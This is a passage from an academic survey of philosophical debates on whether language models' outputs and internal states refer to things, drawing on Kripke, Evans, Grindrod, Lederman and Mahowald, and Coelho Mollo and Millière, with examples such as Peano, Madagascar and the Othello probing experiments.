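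They add that a general intention to talk as the community does would not be enough, because the community uses "bat" for two kinds of thing and a speaker has to mean one of them. Names raise the same problem. Suppose a model's "Muhammad" stood for the main causal source of the model's data about that name, and this source was a famous boxer. A chatbot that told some other Muhammad his credit score would then be referring to the boxer. They say the vectors themselves also raise the problem of selecting among causes. Not every effect represents its cause, so a vector does not stand for Peano merely because Peano is its main source.

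The case of Muhammad is a good objection to a theory that assigns the same bearer to every use of a name. It is less effective against a theory on which a model can take over several uses of the name and the conversation determines which one applies. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that only an intention could determine this, so whether the second theory avoids the objection depends largely on whether a model could have one.

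### A thin intention

Mandelkern and Linzen allow that reference might require only an implicit intention to follow the community's use of a word, the kind a small child has. As reasons to think models could have such an intention, they note that people readily describe a robotic arm as intending to pick up a cup, and that models plausibly learn to represent writers' communicative intentions in order to predict their words. However, intending might require consciousness, an understanding of other minds, or goals of one's own. They warn against holding models to a higher standard than children.

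Whether a model could have such an intention depends partly on what an intention is. Some philosophers, following Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, hold that a system has an intention if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it does. Suppose a chatbot uses "Peano" for the aardvark when the animal's owner asks about feeding, and for the mathematician when she asks about arithmetic. It behaves as though it intended to follow her usage, which on this view counts in favour of its having that intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye define implicit intentions by a system's internal structure, so the behaviour alone would not persuade them.

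Millière and Buckner raise a different doubt, about whether a model can intend to get something across. A person's communicative intentions are fairly stable and fit with the person's other plans and beliefs. For example, a professor's intention to explain an objection to utilitarianism belongs to a larger intention to teach. It is not clear that models are subject to the same demands of rational coherence. But Kripke's condition is much weaker, since it requires only an intention to keep a name's reference.

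Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever reject such doubts altogether in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). They start from everyday observations, for example that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France, and argue that it is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. If they are right, the need for an intention is no obstacle. But a critic who denies that models have intentions will probably also deny that ChatGPT understands the question.

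A thin intention would solve the aardvark problem, because a model that had one would be continuing the use it learned from human writers. It would not solve the oxygen problem, because an intention to use "water" as other people do only passes on whatever reference the word already has. If nothing had settled whether the word stood for H₂O or oxygen, the intention would not settle it either.

### Meaning from the language

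Jessica Pepp defends the view that a model can refer without intending to, as the title of *Reference without intentions in large language models* (2025) suggests. Her talk *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?* draws on Kaplan's distinction between two views of how words get their meaning. On the "subjectivist" view, they get it from the beliefs and intentions of the person who produces them. On the "consumerist" view, they get it from the language in use, whatever the producer believes or intends. Pepp holds that human language has both kinds of meaning and that model output has only the consumerist kind. She thinks people who call a model's meaning an illusion have considered only the subjectivist kind.

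English already contains "Peano" as a name for Peano, so on this view a model that writes English can use the name with that reference. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would ask which of the two words "bat" a model is using when it writes those letters. The conversation may settle this. Sita's mistake about the window shows that a speaker's intention can override what the situation suggests, but the situation may still settle the reference when there is no such intention. If someone asks a chatbot which mammals can fly and it answers "bats", the question may be enough to make the word stand for the animals. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that readers will interpret the answer this way, but regard the interpretation as a useful pretence.

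Pepp's view doesn't solve the oxygen problem, because it assumes that "water" has a reference in English. Pepp can defend reference in models without solving that problem, because people gave English words their references, and a theory of how they did so can appeal to their intentions.

Another proposal looks for the missing intention in the people who build a model. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* rejects Koch's claim that models join human chains of communication, but suggests that designers' intentions can give a model's outputs meaning and truth-value. Designers presumably want a chatbot to produce true sentences of English, but few have any intention about Peano. Such a general intention would have to rely on English to connect the name with the man, so this proposal too leaves the oxygen problem to a theory of human language.

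### Conditions without human psychology

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) had earlier taken the more cautious view that a machine's outputs can refer without human-like intentions. They discuss SmartCredit, an imaginary neural network that classifies loan applicants by risk. Nobody introduced the system to the property of being high risk by pointing at it, and the system does not intend to preserve anyone's reference. It therefore fails Kripke's conditions for reference, taken literally. Cappelen and Dever think this shows that the conditions are biased towards humans. Kripke described how humans secure reference, and they want a more abstract description that people and machines satisfy in different ways.

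In SmartCredit's case, training replaces the naming ceremony. Programmers label old cases "high risk" or "low risk", and an algorithm adjusts the network until its outputs come close to the labels. The outputs are about high risk because the programmers trained the network on that property. For names, Cappelen and Dever borrow Evans's idea of a dominant source. The system can refer to an applicant called Lucie if she is the dominant causal source of the information it received about her, even if some of it is false.

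The oxygen problem arises again here. Suppose a programmer mistakenly labels three reliable borrowers "high risk". The labels then fit the property of being either high risk or one of those three people better than the property of being high risk. The formula that scores the network's errors may matter too. The Brier score squares the gap between the network's probability and the correct answer, while the log-loss score uses the logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct answer. If the network gives a high-risk applicant a 0.001 probability of being high risk rather than 0.01, the Brier penalty rises by less than 2 per cent and the log-loss penalty by 50 per cent. Networks trained with these scores can make different mistakes, and Cappelen and Dever consider whether the networks might therefore represent different properties.

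Cappelen and Dever choose among the candidates by adapting a principle from the philosopher Timothy Williamson. He imagines Alex, who believes he can read character in faces. Alex looks at Bea and says that she has three traits. She has none of them, but a stranger in New Zealand has all three. If the right interpretation were the one that gave Alex the most true beliefs, his word "she" would refer to the stranger. Williamson suggests choosing the interpretation that gives Alex the most knowledge instead. "She" then refers to Bea, because she is the one Alex knows things about, such as that she is in front of him. In Cappelen and Dever's version, the right theory of what an AI system's outputs are about is the one that gives the most knowledge to the system's interpreters, rather than to the system itself.

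Unlike the other replies, this one offers a way to choose between H₂O and oxygen without appealing to what the first speakers meant. If a chatbot outputs "Water boils at 100 degrees at sea level", readers can learn something by taking the sentence to be about H₂O, but would form a false belief if they took it to be about oxygen. But the principle makes what an output is about depend on its interpreters' aims, as Cappelen and Dever accept. They describe a system that starts with economic data for the whole United States and comes to concentrate on California. Whether its forecasts are about the national economy or California's may depend on what its users want to know. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that readers should choose the interpretation from which they stand to learn most, but see no reason to think this choice gives the output a meaning.

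A defender of models does not need Cappelen and Dever's principle to explain what the word "Peano" in an output refers to, because people settled long ago which man the name stands for. But no one has decided what an activation stands for, and neither the conventions of English nor a thin intention to follow them determines which of its many causes it is about. The interests of interpreters might determine this, but the activation would then be about Peano only because of those interests, and would lack what Coelho Mollo and Millière call intrinsic meaning. Millière and Buckner suggest that intrinsic meaning may require a function that a state acquires through learning or selection.

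## The view that outputs borrow their meaning from human language

The words in an output could be about Peano even if nothing inside the model is. Samuel Wheeler gives an everyday example of this in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*. He and his son share a first name and an email account, and their bank sends messages there for "SAMUEL". Each message is for one particular Samuel, although nobody at the bank is thinking of either man when it goes out. Wheeler meant himself when he filled in the bank's form, and the computer takes the name from that form. Several philosophers think that a language model's words also borrow their reference from people, but they disagree about how.

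### Producers and consumers

Gareth Evans developed a theory of borrowing for human speakers in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982, published posthumously). *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (Grindrod 2024) applies it to models. On this theory, each name belongs to a naming practice, which includes the information that a community associates with the name's bearer. Some of that information may be false. The practice of using the name "Peano" concerns Peano, rather than whoever best fits the information, because of people Evans calls producers, who can recognise Peano and deal with him directly, and so can add to what the community knows. Peano's students in Turin were producers. Consumers only draw on the information in circulation. Everybody alive today is a consumer of Peano's name, but we still use it to refer to him.

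According to Sainsbury (2025), in *"Adequate Ideas" and Proper Names*, Evans thought it was easy to become a consumer, because people can pick up a name just by hearing sentences that contain it. But Evans also accepted a version of Russell's Principle, so he thought it was much harder to think about the name's bearer. When Kripke described a passer-by who knows only that Feynman is some physicist or other, Evans replied that the passer-by might be able to say something about Feynman without being able to think about him.

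Sainsbury denies that speakers can use a name to refer to someone without thinking about that person. Suppose a lecturer tells new students that David Hume was an eighteenth-century empiricist. On Evans's view, some of them might then write essays that refer to Hume without expressing any thoughts about him, and Sainsbury doubts that anyone could tell which essays these were. He argues that the students intend to refer to Hume when they use his name, and that intending something about a person is a way of thinking about that person.

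This is convincing about the students, but it depends on their having an intention. Sainsbury accepts that people sometimes say things they cannot think. For example, a bilingual friend might tell you when to utter a sentence in a language you don't know. You would arguably be saying what the sentence means without understanding it. Evans called such speakers mouthpieces. A model without intentions would be a mouthpiece in everything it produced. But if a model intended to refer to Peano, Sainsbury's argument would imply that it was also thinking about him.

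### How Madagascar changed places

Evans's interest in bodies of information came partly from the problem that "Madagascar" poses for Kripke's chains. The name originally referred to part of the African mainland, but Marco Polo misunderstood it and applied it to the island, believing that he was following local usage. *Proper name change* (1998) explains that a chain of communication connects our use of the name to Polo's, and his to the mainland, so on Kripke's picture we should still be referring to the mainland. But we are obviously referring to the island. Kripke's condition that speakers must intend to use a name as their sources used it doesn't help, since Polo did intend this. *Madagascar revisited* (2014) dates the decisive change to the sixteenth century, long after Polo's death, but the problem is the same whoever made the mistake.

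Evans's solution, in a 1973 paper, was his theory of dominant sources. According to *Evans*, a set of University of Washington lecture notes on the paper, he thought the important causal link runs from the object to speakers' information, not from the first naming to later uses. Most of what people now believe about Madagascar comes from the island, so the name refers to the island.

He illustrated the theory with a boy nicknamed Turnip who leaves his home town. Fifty years later a stranger settles nearby as a hermit. The older residents mistake him for the boy and call him Turnip, and the younger ones learn the name from them. If the older residents die having passed on little about the boy, most of what people associate with "Turnip" comes from the hermit, and the name now refers to him. If they passed on a great deal, it may still refer to the boy.

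Kripke's defenders have answers to this. Sainsbury argues that names never change their bearers. On his view, Polo tried to join an existing practice, failed, and so helped to start a new name with the same spelling. In the same way, David Hume and David Kaplan have different names that are both spelled "David". Michaelson (2022) defends a causal theory meant to let names change their reference. Both add to the simple chain, which on its own would give "Madagascar" the wrong bearer.

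### Models as consumers

Grindrod argues that language models are consumers of naming practices because they have stored the information that belongs to those practices. A model can answer questions about Peano, then rephrase and expand on its answers when asked. Grindrod also cites tests in which models such as GPT-2 sorted names into types, for example by labelling "Barbara" as a person and "NHS" as an organisation. These tests are weaker evidence, since "person" fits Gödel as well as Peano. A sceptic could object that a model stores only the probabilities of words. Grindrod replies that the meanings of words affect where people use them, so a system that has learned those probabilities in enough detail may have captured facts about meaning too.

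According to Grindrod, models are only ever consumers, because they never deal directly with the things they write about. If so, the sceptic is partly right, since models depend on people to keep words connected to the world. This doesn't set models apart from us when they use the name "Peano", because we depend on dead producers in the same way. Grindrod's claim is less secure for current systems than for text-only ones. For example, a robot that can recognise a particular mug and pick it up seems to meet some of Evans's conditions for being a producer.

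Consumers can sometimes affect a practice. Grindrod imagines an influential ancient historian who spreads a falsehood about Aristotle, and allows that a model with enough influence could do something similar. On Evans's theory, a model could also change who a name refers to. If chatbots confused Peano with one of his colleagues, and people came to learn nearly everything about "Peano" from chatbots, the colleague could in time become the dominant source of the information and so the bearer of the name.

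Evans would not have counted a system without intentions as a user of a name, because he required speakers to show that they intend to take part in a particular naming practice. Grindrod drops this condition, which was there mainly to settle which practice a speaker is joining when several people or things have the same name. In its place, Grindrod suggests using Michaelson's idea that later events can settle what a word referred to. If a chatbot mentions Peano and the conversation goes on to his lectures, the name referred to the mathematician and not to something else called Peano. This idea would not help when nobody follows up on an answer, although the earlier conversation might.

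Grindrod reaches a similar result from the work of the philosopher Ruth Millikan. Millikan holds that people keep copying a word because both speakers and hearers benefit from it, and that a particular use gets its meaning from this history of copying, whatever the speaker is thinking. Grindrod thinks a model's output is part of that history, unlike the ants' trail at the picnic, because during training the model has picked up on the factors that led people to repeat the word.

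### New sentences from old words

A photocopy of a biography of Peano refers to him because a person wrote the original. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, ask whether the same explanation could work for a language model. The view that it could, which they call "bibliotechnism", holds that a model is a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press, and has no beliefs, desires or intentions. Its words can have meaning only derivatively, through words that people produced. Nobody needs to supervise the copying, since the names on a copy would still refer even if the page had blown into a faulty photocopier by accident.

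The obvious difficulty is that language models, unlike photocopiers, write sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald address this by considering n-gram models, which choose each word based on the n − 1 words before it. If n is 1,000, the model mostly copies passages from its training text, so its output has meaning just as a photocopy does. If n is 1, it copies single words at random, regardless of context. When it produces "Peano", it has copied a word that somebody used to refer to Peano, so the copy refers to him too. But if it happened to produce "Peano taught in Turin", Lederman and Mahowald would say that the sentence as a whole meant nothing, because its words came together only by luck. They think much the same of a model where n is 2, because when it outputs "Shakespeare wrote plays", only the verb connects the first word to the last.

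They then imagine a program that takes a sentence and replaces each name in it with another. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might produce "Plato was born in 1564". Perhaps nobody has ever written this sentence, but it seems false rather than meaningless. The program reliably keeps the original's grammar, so the new sentence gets its structure from the original and its name from another source.

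Grammar alone would not be enough to give a language model's output meaning, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but nonsense. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the important property is intelligibility, which a sentence has if somebody could understand it by following the conventions of the language. Models trained on intelligible text nearly always produce intelligible text, and models trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. This is evidence that the intelligibility of the training text helps to explain why the output is intelligible. A new sentence, whether true or false, can then borrow the meanings of its words from human uses of them, and what they call the "glue" between the words from the intelligibility of human text.

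This is a plausible account of how a model could write a new and meaningful sentence about Peano. But the comparison with copying is loose, because a photocopied name has one original, whereas a model's "Peano" depends on thousands of human uses, some of which may have been about a pet aardvark. The sentence's intelligibility doesn't determine which of those uses fix what the name refers to, since "Peano was hungry" is intelligible whether it is about the man or the aardvark.

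### Names that a model invents

Lederman and Mahowald also raise a problem for the view they defend. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person and state true facts about that person under an invented name. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the eighteenth century, wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the reaction that ended the Terror. They take the name to refer to Robespierre. If so, the name didn't borrow its reference from the training text, where nobody had used "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre. In their other example, a model draws a new picture out of typed characters, names its parts and describes the picture using those names. Nobody could have referred to these parts before, because they didn't exist.

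If the invented names have derivative reference, they must get it from some other human source. Lederman and Mahowald consider four:

- The people who rated the model's answers during fine-tuning may have provided it. But models without this training also produce text that seems meaningful, and could probably do the task well enough.
- The model's creators may have intended its words to refer, much as a thermometer's maker intends its readings to stand for temperatures that nobody has thought of. But suppose one team built a model to measure how probable sentences are, and another built the same model as a chatbot. It would be odd if only the second model's names referred.
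- The user may have intended the new name to stand for whoever the text describes. But a program generating random prompts could have hit on the same request by chance, and they think the name would still have referred to Robespierre.
- Readers may give the name its reference. They find this the most promising reply, and discuss Cappelen and Dever's appeal to interpreters' knowledge. But if a frog had evolved to croak something like "rain" only on nights before rain, listeners could learn about the weather from it, and the croak would still not be a word.

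If models had intentions, this problem would not arise, because a model could introduce a name as people do, by intending to use it for something. Lederman and Mahowald connect this with interpretationism, Dennett and Davidson's view that a system has states such as intentions and beliefs if attributing them explains its behaviour well. A good explanation is accurate, covers many situations and is easy to use. Suppose we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history, and it then says that Lu teaches students and reads French. It is far easier to explain this by supposing that the model believes Lu is such a professor than by working from the weights. Attributing beliefs can be useful even when the model makes things up. If it says without evidence that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge.

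They conclude that invented names are some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions in the interpretationist sense. They are sceptical that models are conscious.

The evidence depends on the judgement that the invented names refer. Much of what GPT-4 wrote about Marion Starlight also fits Louis de Saint-Just, who sat on the same committee as Robespierre and was guillotined on the same day. Nothing in the text shows that the model had settled on either man before it began to write. If it hadn't, "Marion Starlight" may refer to nobody, even if readers can easily guess a name. Lederman and Mahowald themselves have "some sympathy" with the view that most model output has meaning but invented names do not refer, although they consider it a drawback that this view treats apparently meaningful text as meaningless.

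A name might also get its reference from the surrounding words. Suppose a model writes that "Orlando Quill" published axioms for arithmetic in 1889 and taught in Turin. The other words in the sentence have meanings that the model can borrow, and together they describe Peano. Le Verrier may have used a description to name Neptune, so perhaps this description makes "Orlando Quill" refer to Peano. On the standard theory, though, a description fixes what a name refers to only if somebody intends it to. A defender of borrowing would have to show that the conventions of English can fix reference without such an intention. This is easiest to believe when the model writes a naming sentence, such as "I will call the left-hand tower Zib".

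Lederman and Mahowald's whole argument rests on the stipulation that only agents with beliefs, desires and intentions can produce words whose meaning is not derivative. Grindrod objects to this assumption and asks whether a system without such states could still use words meaningfully in its own right. The objection is fair, but Grindrod's own account doesn't explain invented names either, because a consumer draws on an existing practice and there was no practice of calling anyone "Marion Starlight".

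### Words as parts of a language

Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, traces borrowed meaning to the language as a whole. The philosopher J. L. Austin used the term "phatic act" for producing words as words of a certain vocabulary and grammar. Green can perform one in Swahili by saying "Mbwa anabweka", which means that the dog barks, even if he doesn't know what it means, as long as he is sensitive to its grammar, for instance to the fact that "mbwa" is a noun. "Mbwa" then refers to dogs, and what he has said may be true. If dust happened to settle in the same shape, it would not form words. Models are very sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and that their words have their usual meanings.

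Green's account covers more than Koch's, which applies only to names and kind terms. It also covers words such as "every" and "not", which nobody introduced by pointing at anything. When the training text uses "Aristotle" for both the philosopher and the shipping magnate, Green says the name is ambiguous in the model's output. The rest of the sentence often shows which man it stands for, but sometimes there is no answer, as when people use the name.

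Green also doubts Koch's claim that models apply words the same way as the people who wrote the training text. A model builds vectors from statistics, which is apparently not how people learn to speak, and a text-only model cannot look at a beach ball and call it red. Koch replies that he never said the mechanisms were alike. People can refer to things they couldn't recognise, and someone who couldn't apologise or give a warning could still use a name.

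Koch replies that phatic acts require the intentions that Green hoped to do without. Austin's definition requires the speaker to utter the words "as belonging to" a vocabulary, and Koch takes this to mean intending them to belong to it. If an English speaker's cough sounds exactly like "go", he argues, she hasn't used the word, because she didn't intend to. But Green can explain this example without mentioning intentions, since the speaker's knowledge of grammar did not help produce the cough.

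Koch's other counterexample is stronger. Suppose he makes up a name at random, "Buguhajorishka", and somebody he has never heard of happens to have that name. Koch knows English grammar, but he has not referred to this person. Grammar allows both "Peano" and "Gödel" to be the subject of a sentence, but it doesn't determine whom either name refers to. Green could answer that Koch's invention is not the same word as the stranger's name. But to explain why a model's "Peano" *is* the same word as ours, he would have to mention where the model got it, which is the kind of history that Koch relies on.

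### The designers' intentions

Wheeler thinks that training breaks the chain of speakers on which Koch relies. In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* he compares training to counting how often "and" occurs in a shelf of philosophy books. Whether the books mean anything makes no difference to the count. He argues that ChatGPT's outputs can still be true because of what its designers built it to do. In the same way, a thermostat that displays the temperature displays a truth, although it intends nothing, because its makers designed it to do so.

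Wheeler imagines an exact duplicate of a language model that came into existence by accident, without any training on human text. He concedes that its outputs would not be truths, even if they matched ChatGPT's word for word. He therefore disagrees with Koch less than it first appears, since both think that the outputs of language models have meaning only because people wrote the training text meaningfully. Some of his evidence for the remaining difference is weak. He reports that when he asked ChatGPT how it works, its answers matched his view, but those answers repeat what people have published about such systems.

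Wheeler suggests that a model's "Peano" is connected with the man because the model treats names more or less as detailed descriptions, which is the theory that Kripke attacked. A model trained on a great deal of text about Peano's life may have descriptions that fit only him. But on Wheeler's suggestion, a small model trained on Luke's one-sentence article would refer to Gödel. On Koch's view, or on Evans's theory as Grindrod adapts it, the small model's output could still be about Peano, and false.

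### True sentences without a thought

On all these accounts, a model's output "Peano taught in Bologna" can be false because of where Peano taught, even if the model has no thought about him. Even Lederman and Mahowald's name-swapping program could turn "Gödel was a logician" into the true sentence "Peano was a logician", and nobody would suppose that it was thinking of either man. So if borrowing is enough for words to refer, the fact that an output is true or false of Peano is no evidence that the model is thinking about him.

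A long run of correct answers to new questions is evidence that a model has a large store of information connected with the name, which the name-swapping program lacks. But on Evans's account, a consumer can have such information and use the name to refer without being able to think about its bearer. Mistakes don't show that a model can think about the bearer either. Luke's sentence about incompleteness was false because his word stood for Peano. The same sentence in a model's output would be false for the same reason, whether or not the model had any beliefs about Peano.

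## The view that internal states refer when training gives them the job of carrying information

Nobody uses a pattern of activation as a name, so if one is about Peano, something other than a naming practice must explain why. Philosophers who study animal minds face the same problem with brain cells, since nobody assigns meanings to those either. Many of them start from the idea that a brain state can carry information about the world, then add conditions on how the brain uses that information and why it has the state. Several philosophers have applied this approach to language models.

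### Carrying information

Smoke carries information about fire, and a thermometer about temperature. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, note that philosophers define this relation in several ways, all of which use probability. Under the philosopher Fred Dretske's strict definition, a state carries the information that something is so only if the state makes it certain, given suitable background conditions. Under a looser definition, which suits neural networks better, a state carries information about a condition when the state's occurrence changes the probability of that condition.

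Suppose, to use invented figures, that 1 per cent of the passages a model processes are about Peano. A certain activation occurs in 90 per cent of those passages and in 1 per cent of the others. Out of 10,000 passages, 100 are about Peano, and the activation occurs in 90 of them. It also occurs in 99 of the remaining 9,900. It therefore occurs 189 times in all, and 90 of those 189 passages, or about 48 per cent, are about Peano. In symbols:

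P(about Peano | active) = (0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 0.48

So the activation raises the probability that a passage is about Peano from 1 per cent to about 48 per cent. That is enough for the activation to carry information about whether the passage is about him on the looser definition, but not enough for it to carry the information that the passage is about him on Dretske's.

The same activation carries information about the string "Peano". If the string occurs in 1 per cent of passages, and these are nearly all the passages about the man, the activation raises the probability of the string about as much as it raises the probability that the passage is about him. It probably raises the probability of the word "Turin" too. We can't tell from these figures whether the activation is about the man, his name or his city. The oxygen problem had the same form, because oxygen was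 present wherever anyone pointed to water.

Another complication is that people wrote most texts about Peano when he was not nearby, whereas smoke usually occurs near a fire. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, regards this as a serious obstacle to using information to explain a model's content, because people often write about things that are absent, past or fictional. In the invented example, the activation carries information about a passage's topic, and the passage has a topic only because its author was already writing about somebody.

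Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a model's states depend on human meaning in this way. They call a representation basic if its content doesn't derive from anything else that has content. Brain cells that respond to edges are probably basic in this sense, but a model's states about enriched uranium are not. Most people's thoughts about uranium also depend on testimony, though, and nobody concludes that those thoughts are about uranium only because someone interprets them that way.

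### Use, function and error

If carrying information were enough for representation, nearly everything would represent something, because every effect carries information about its cause. The rings in a tree trunk carry information about past rainfall, but the tree does nothing with it. Many theorists therefore add that the system must use the state because of the information it carries. For example, cells in V1, a part of the mammalian brain, respond to edges, and later stages of vision use their activity to detect things such as food.

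Researchers can test whether a language model uses the information its internal states carry. They often begin with a probe, a small separate program that learns to predict some feature from the model's activations alone. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Probes predicted whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7 per cent.

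This result alone did not show that the model used any information about the board. As Goldstein and Levinstein point out, the activations might have recorded only the list of moves, and the probe might have learned to compute the board from those moves. So the researchers altered the activations the probe read to match a board on which one piece had changed colour. The model's predictions changed to fit the altered board, which is good evidence that the model had been using those activations to keep track of the game.

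Use is still not enough, because a representation has to be capable of being wrong. In the invented example, the activation occurs in 99 passages that are not about Peano. If it were about whatever makes it occur, it would be about a mixed class of passages, some concerning Peano and some not, so none of the 99 cases would be errors. To count them as errors, we need a standard that the activation can fail to meet.

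Selected functions provide such a standard. On the most widely held theory of biological function, a thing's function is the past effect that explains why things of its kind still exist. Hearts pump blood and also make a noise, but animals have hearts because pumping helped their ancestors survive, so pumping is the function. Similarly, the function of the cells in V1 is to detect edges. In the Kanizsa triangle illusion, people see the sides of a triangle that nobody has drawn. Cells that respond to those sides fail to perform their function, so they misrepresent what is there.

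A state can have a function that it often fails to perform. An animal's predator detector may give many false alarms because missing one predator could be fatal. So if training kept the activation because of the 90 passages about Peano, it could be about him even though it is wrong more often than right.

Mutations in evolution are random, whereas a training algorithm adjusts a model's weights in the direction that reduces error. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that this difference doesn't matter, because both processes tend to keep what works. Training also acts on activations only indirectly, through the weights, so an activation would get its function because training kept the weights that produce it partly for what the activation does.

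A state's function may not settle what the state is about, however. Toads have visual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects, which are often flies. Karen Neander holds that these states represent small, dark, moving objects. Nicholas Shea, discussing frogs, holds that a snap of the tongue succeeds only if it catches a fly, or at least something nutritious. The same question arises for a model's activation that responds to the name "Peano". Training might have kept the activation because it responds to the name, as the toad's state responds to small, dark, moving objects, or because the name usually indicates a particular man.

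Coelho Mollo and Millière think such worries about indeterminacy are misguided if theories of content are scientific theories meant to explain behaviour. That may be a fair response for the toad, because its state represents something outside the toad on either answer. It is less satisfying for a language model, because the choice between the name and the man determines whether the model's state represents the world or only text.

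### How training on text could reach the world

On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, a state refers if it carries information about something, has the function of carrying that information, and affects what the system does because it carries it. They think a text-only model can meet the first condition indirectly, through human writing about things. They add that the arrangement of words often reflects the arrangement of things. For example, "Veni, vidi, vici" lists Caesar's actions in the order he performed them.

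It is harder to show that a model's states have functions that concern the world. The model's immediate function is to predict the next token, and whether it succeeds does not depend on the facts about the world. But a system can perform one function by means of another. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model can also acquire what they call ultimate functions, such as describing the world accurately, by predicting tokens.

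Their main argument concerns fine-tuning on people's preferences. They imagine judges who compare pairs of answers and choose the more truthful one. Direct preference optimisation then adjusts the weights to make the chosen answers more probable and the rejected ones less so. If the judges prefer "Peano taught in Turin" to "Peano taught in Bologna", training will favour states that help to produce the Turin answer. Success in fine-tuning depends on where Peano taught. The model need not become reliable, since a state can have the function of tracking a fact and sometimes fail to track it.

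This argument is based on how the method works. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not identify a particular state that a model has kept because it tracks a fact, but they do have experimental evidence for their more tentative claim that prediction alone can sometimes give states functions of this kind.

They reason that there are far more descriptions than situations. A model could memorise hundreds of sentences about where Peano worked, but it would need less capacity to keep track of the fact and derive the wordings from it. Since a model has a limited number of weights, training may favour the method that needs less capacity. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite a mathematical result according to which reducing a model's prediction error is equivalent to finding a more compact encoding of the text.

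The Othello model is their best evidence. Later researchers found patterns in its activations that marked each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", and when they switched a square from "yours" to "mine", the predicted moves changed to match. Goldstein and Levinstein add that a model trained without one of the four possible opening moves played equally well in games that began with it, so it can't just have memorised games. They also mention evidence that the model chooses moves partly by a patchwork of rules of thumb. That makes its reasoning less elegant, but the rules still start from the state of the board.

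It is unclear how much this shows about Peano. In Othello, the list of moves completely determines the board, so one could describe the position of the pieces as a complicated fact about the list. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly compare the rules to a grammar that allows some moves and excludes others. But no collection of sentences determines where Peano taught, because all of them could be false. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that games are a special case and expect prediction to produce such functions only in limited domains.

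Coelho Mollo and Millière think the examples in a prompt may sometimes play a role similar to that of training. In one experiment, a prompt paired colour words with numerical coordinates for the colours, and the model had to supply coordinates for further words. Its success depended on what the colours are like. They suggest that a model given such examples may select suitable activations as it runs, without any change to its weights.

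On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, a state must have the right history to be about anything. Like Wheeler, they consider an accidental duplicate, in their case an untrained model whose random starting weights happen to match a trained model's exactly. Its states would be about nothing, because no process had selected them for anything. They accept this consequence, as most philosophers with similar theories do for a human duplicate formed by chance. Even a brief period of training could start to give the model's states functions.

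### Cameras and robot bodies

If reference depends on a model's training history, adding a camera or a body does not necessarily give the model any new ability to refer. CLIP, for example, learns to match images with their captions. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that it represents the things in the pictures, because correct matching is the only standard of success in its training.

This seems too quick. If predicting text can favour states that track the world because tracking it is economical, matching thousands of photographs of dogs with their captions should favour states that track dogs. Coelho Mollo and Millière need to explain why the argument from economy works for Othello but not for CLIP. But this problem affects only their choice of example, and they can still say that a camera adds nothing unless training gives some state the function of tracking what the camera shows.

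Their robot example is more convincing. In SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction into steps that a robot can carry out. The robot's successes and failures never change the language model's weights, so the body gives the model's states no new functions. Other systems, such as RT-2, learn to turn images and instructions into movements that achieve a goal, and this training favours states that track objects the robot has to handle. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore conclude that senses and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference, although they can help when training depends on them.

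### Selection for text or for approval

A critic can accept that functions fix content and still deny that training gives a model's states functions that concern the world. Patrick Butlin argued in 2021 that prediction is a task about the relations between words, so a model trained only to predict does not need representations of anything else. According to Grindrod, Butlin has since modified this view, but Grindrod still finds the argument convincing for models that have had only the first stage of training.

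Grindrod uses a thought experiment to argue that a model can succeed at prediction without having states that are about the world. Suppose developers trained a model on a sophisticated artificial language in which no expression stood for anything. The model would probably become good at predicting the text and could write more in the same style. But its states could not be about the world, since the language wasn't.

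The example shows that prediction can succeed without reference to things, but not that it always does. Facts about Peano help to explain why people write what they do about him, while no such facts explain the sentences in the artificial language. Goldstein and Levinstein reply to the general objection by suggesting that representing the world may be a means of predicting text. For example, a model might predict the next line of a physics textbook better if it had some grasp of physics. This is plausible, but the training task doesn't settle whether a model's states refer, so the case for reference has to come from evidence about the internal workings of particular models.

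A theory based on functions can also imply that internal states are about text rather than the world. In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory applies such a theory to an algorithm that produces a vector for each word, and concludes that the vectors describe the contexts in which the words appear. On this analysis, the vector for "Peano" would be about the words that tend to appear near it. The conclusion concerns only this algorithm, and the activations of a large fine-tuned model may have other functions.

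Grindrod has a separate objection to the argument from fine-tuning. People began to ask whether models' outputs have meaning because the models were so impressive, and most of their ability comes from the first stage of training. Grindrod thinks it would be odd if a "relatively marginal procedure" afterwards determined whether they have content. Coelho Mollo and Millière rightly reply that content and impressive performance are separate matters, since fairly simple animals have states with content. A small change in training can also give an existing state a new function, if the state then persists for a new reason.

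A more serious objection to fine-tuning is that it rewards answers that human judges approve of, whether or not they are true. If all the judges believed that Peano proved incompleteness, training would favour that answer. In a common version, the judges' choices are used to train a second network to score answers, and the model then learns to get high scores from it. A state's function might therefore be to track what judges would accept.

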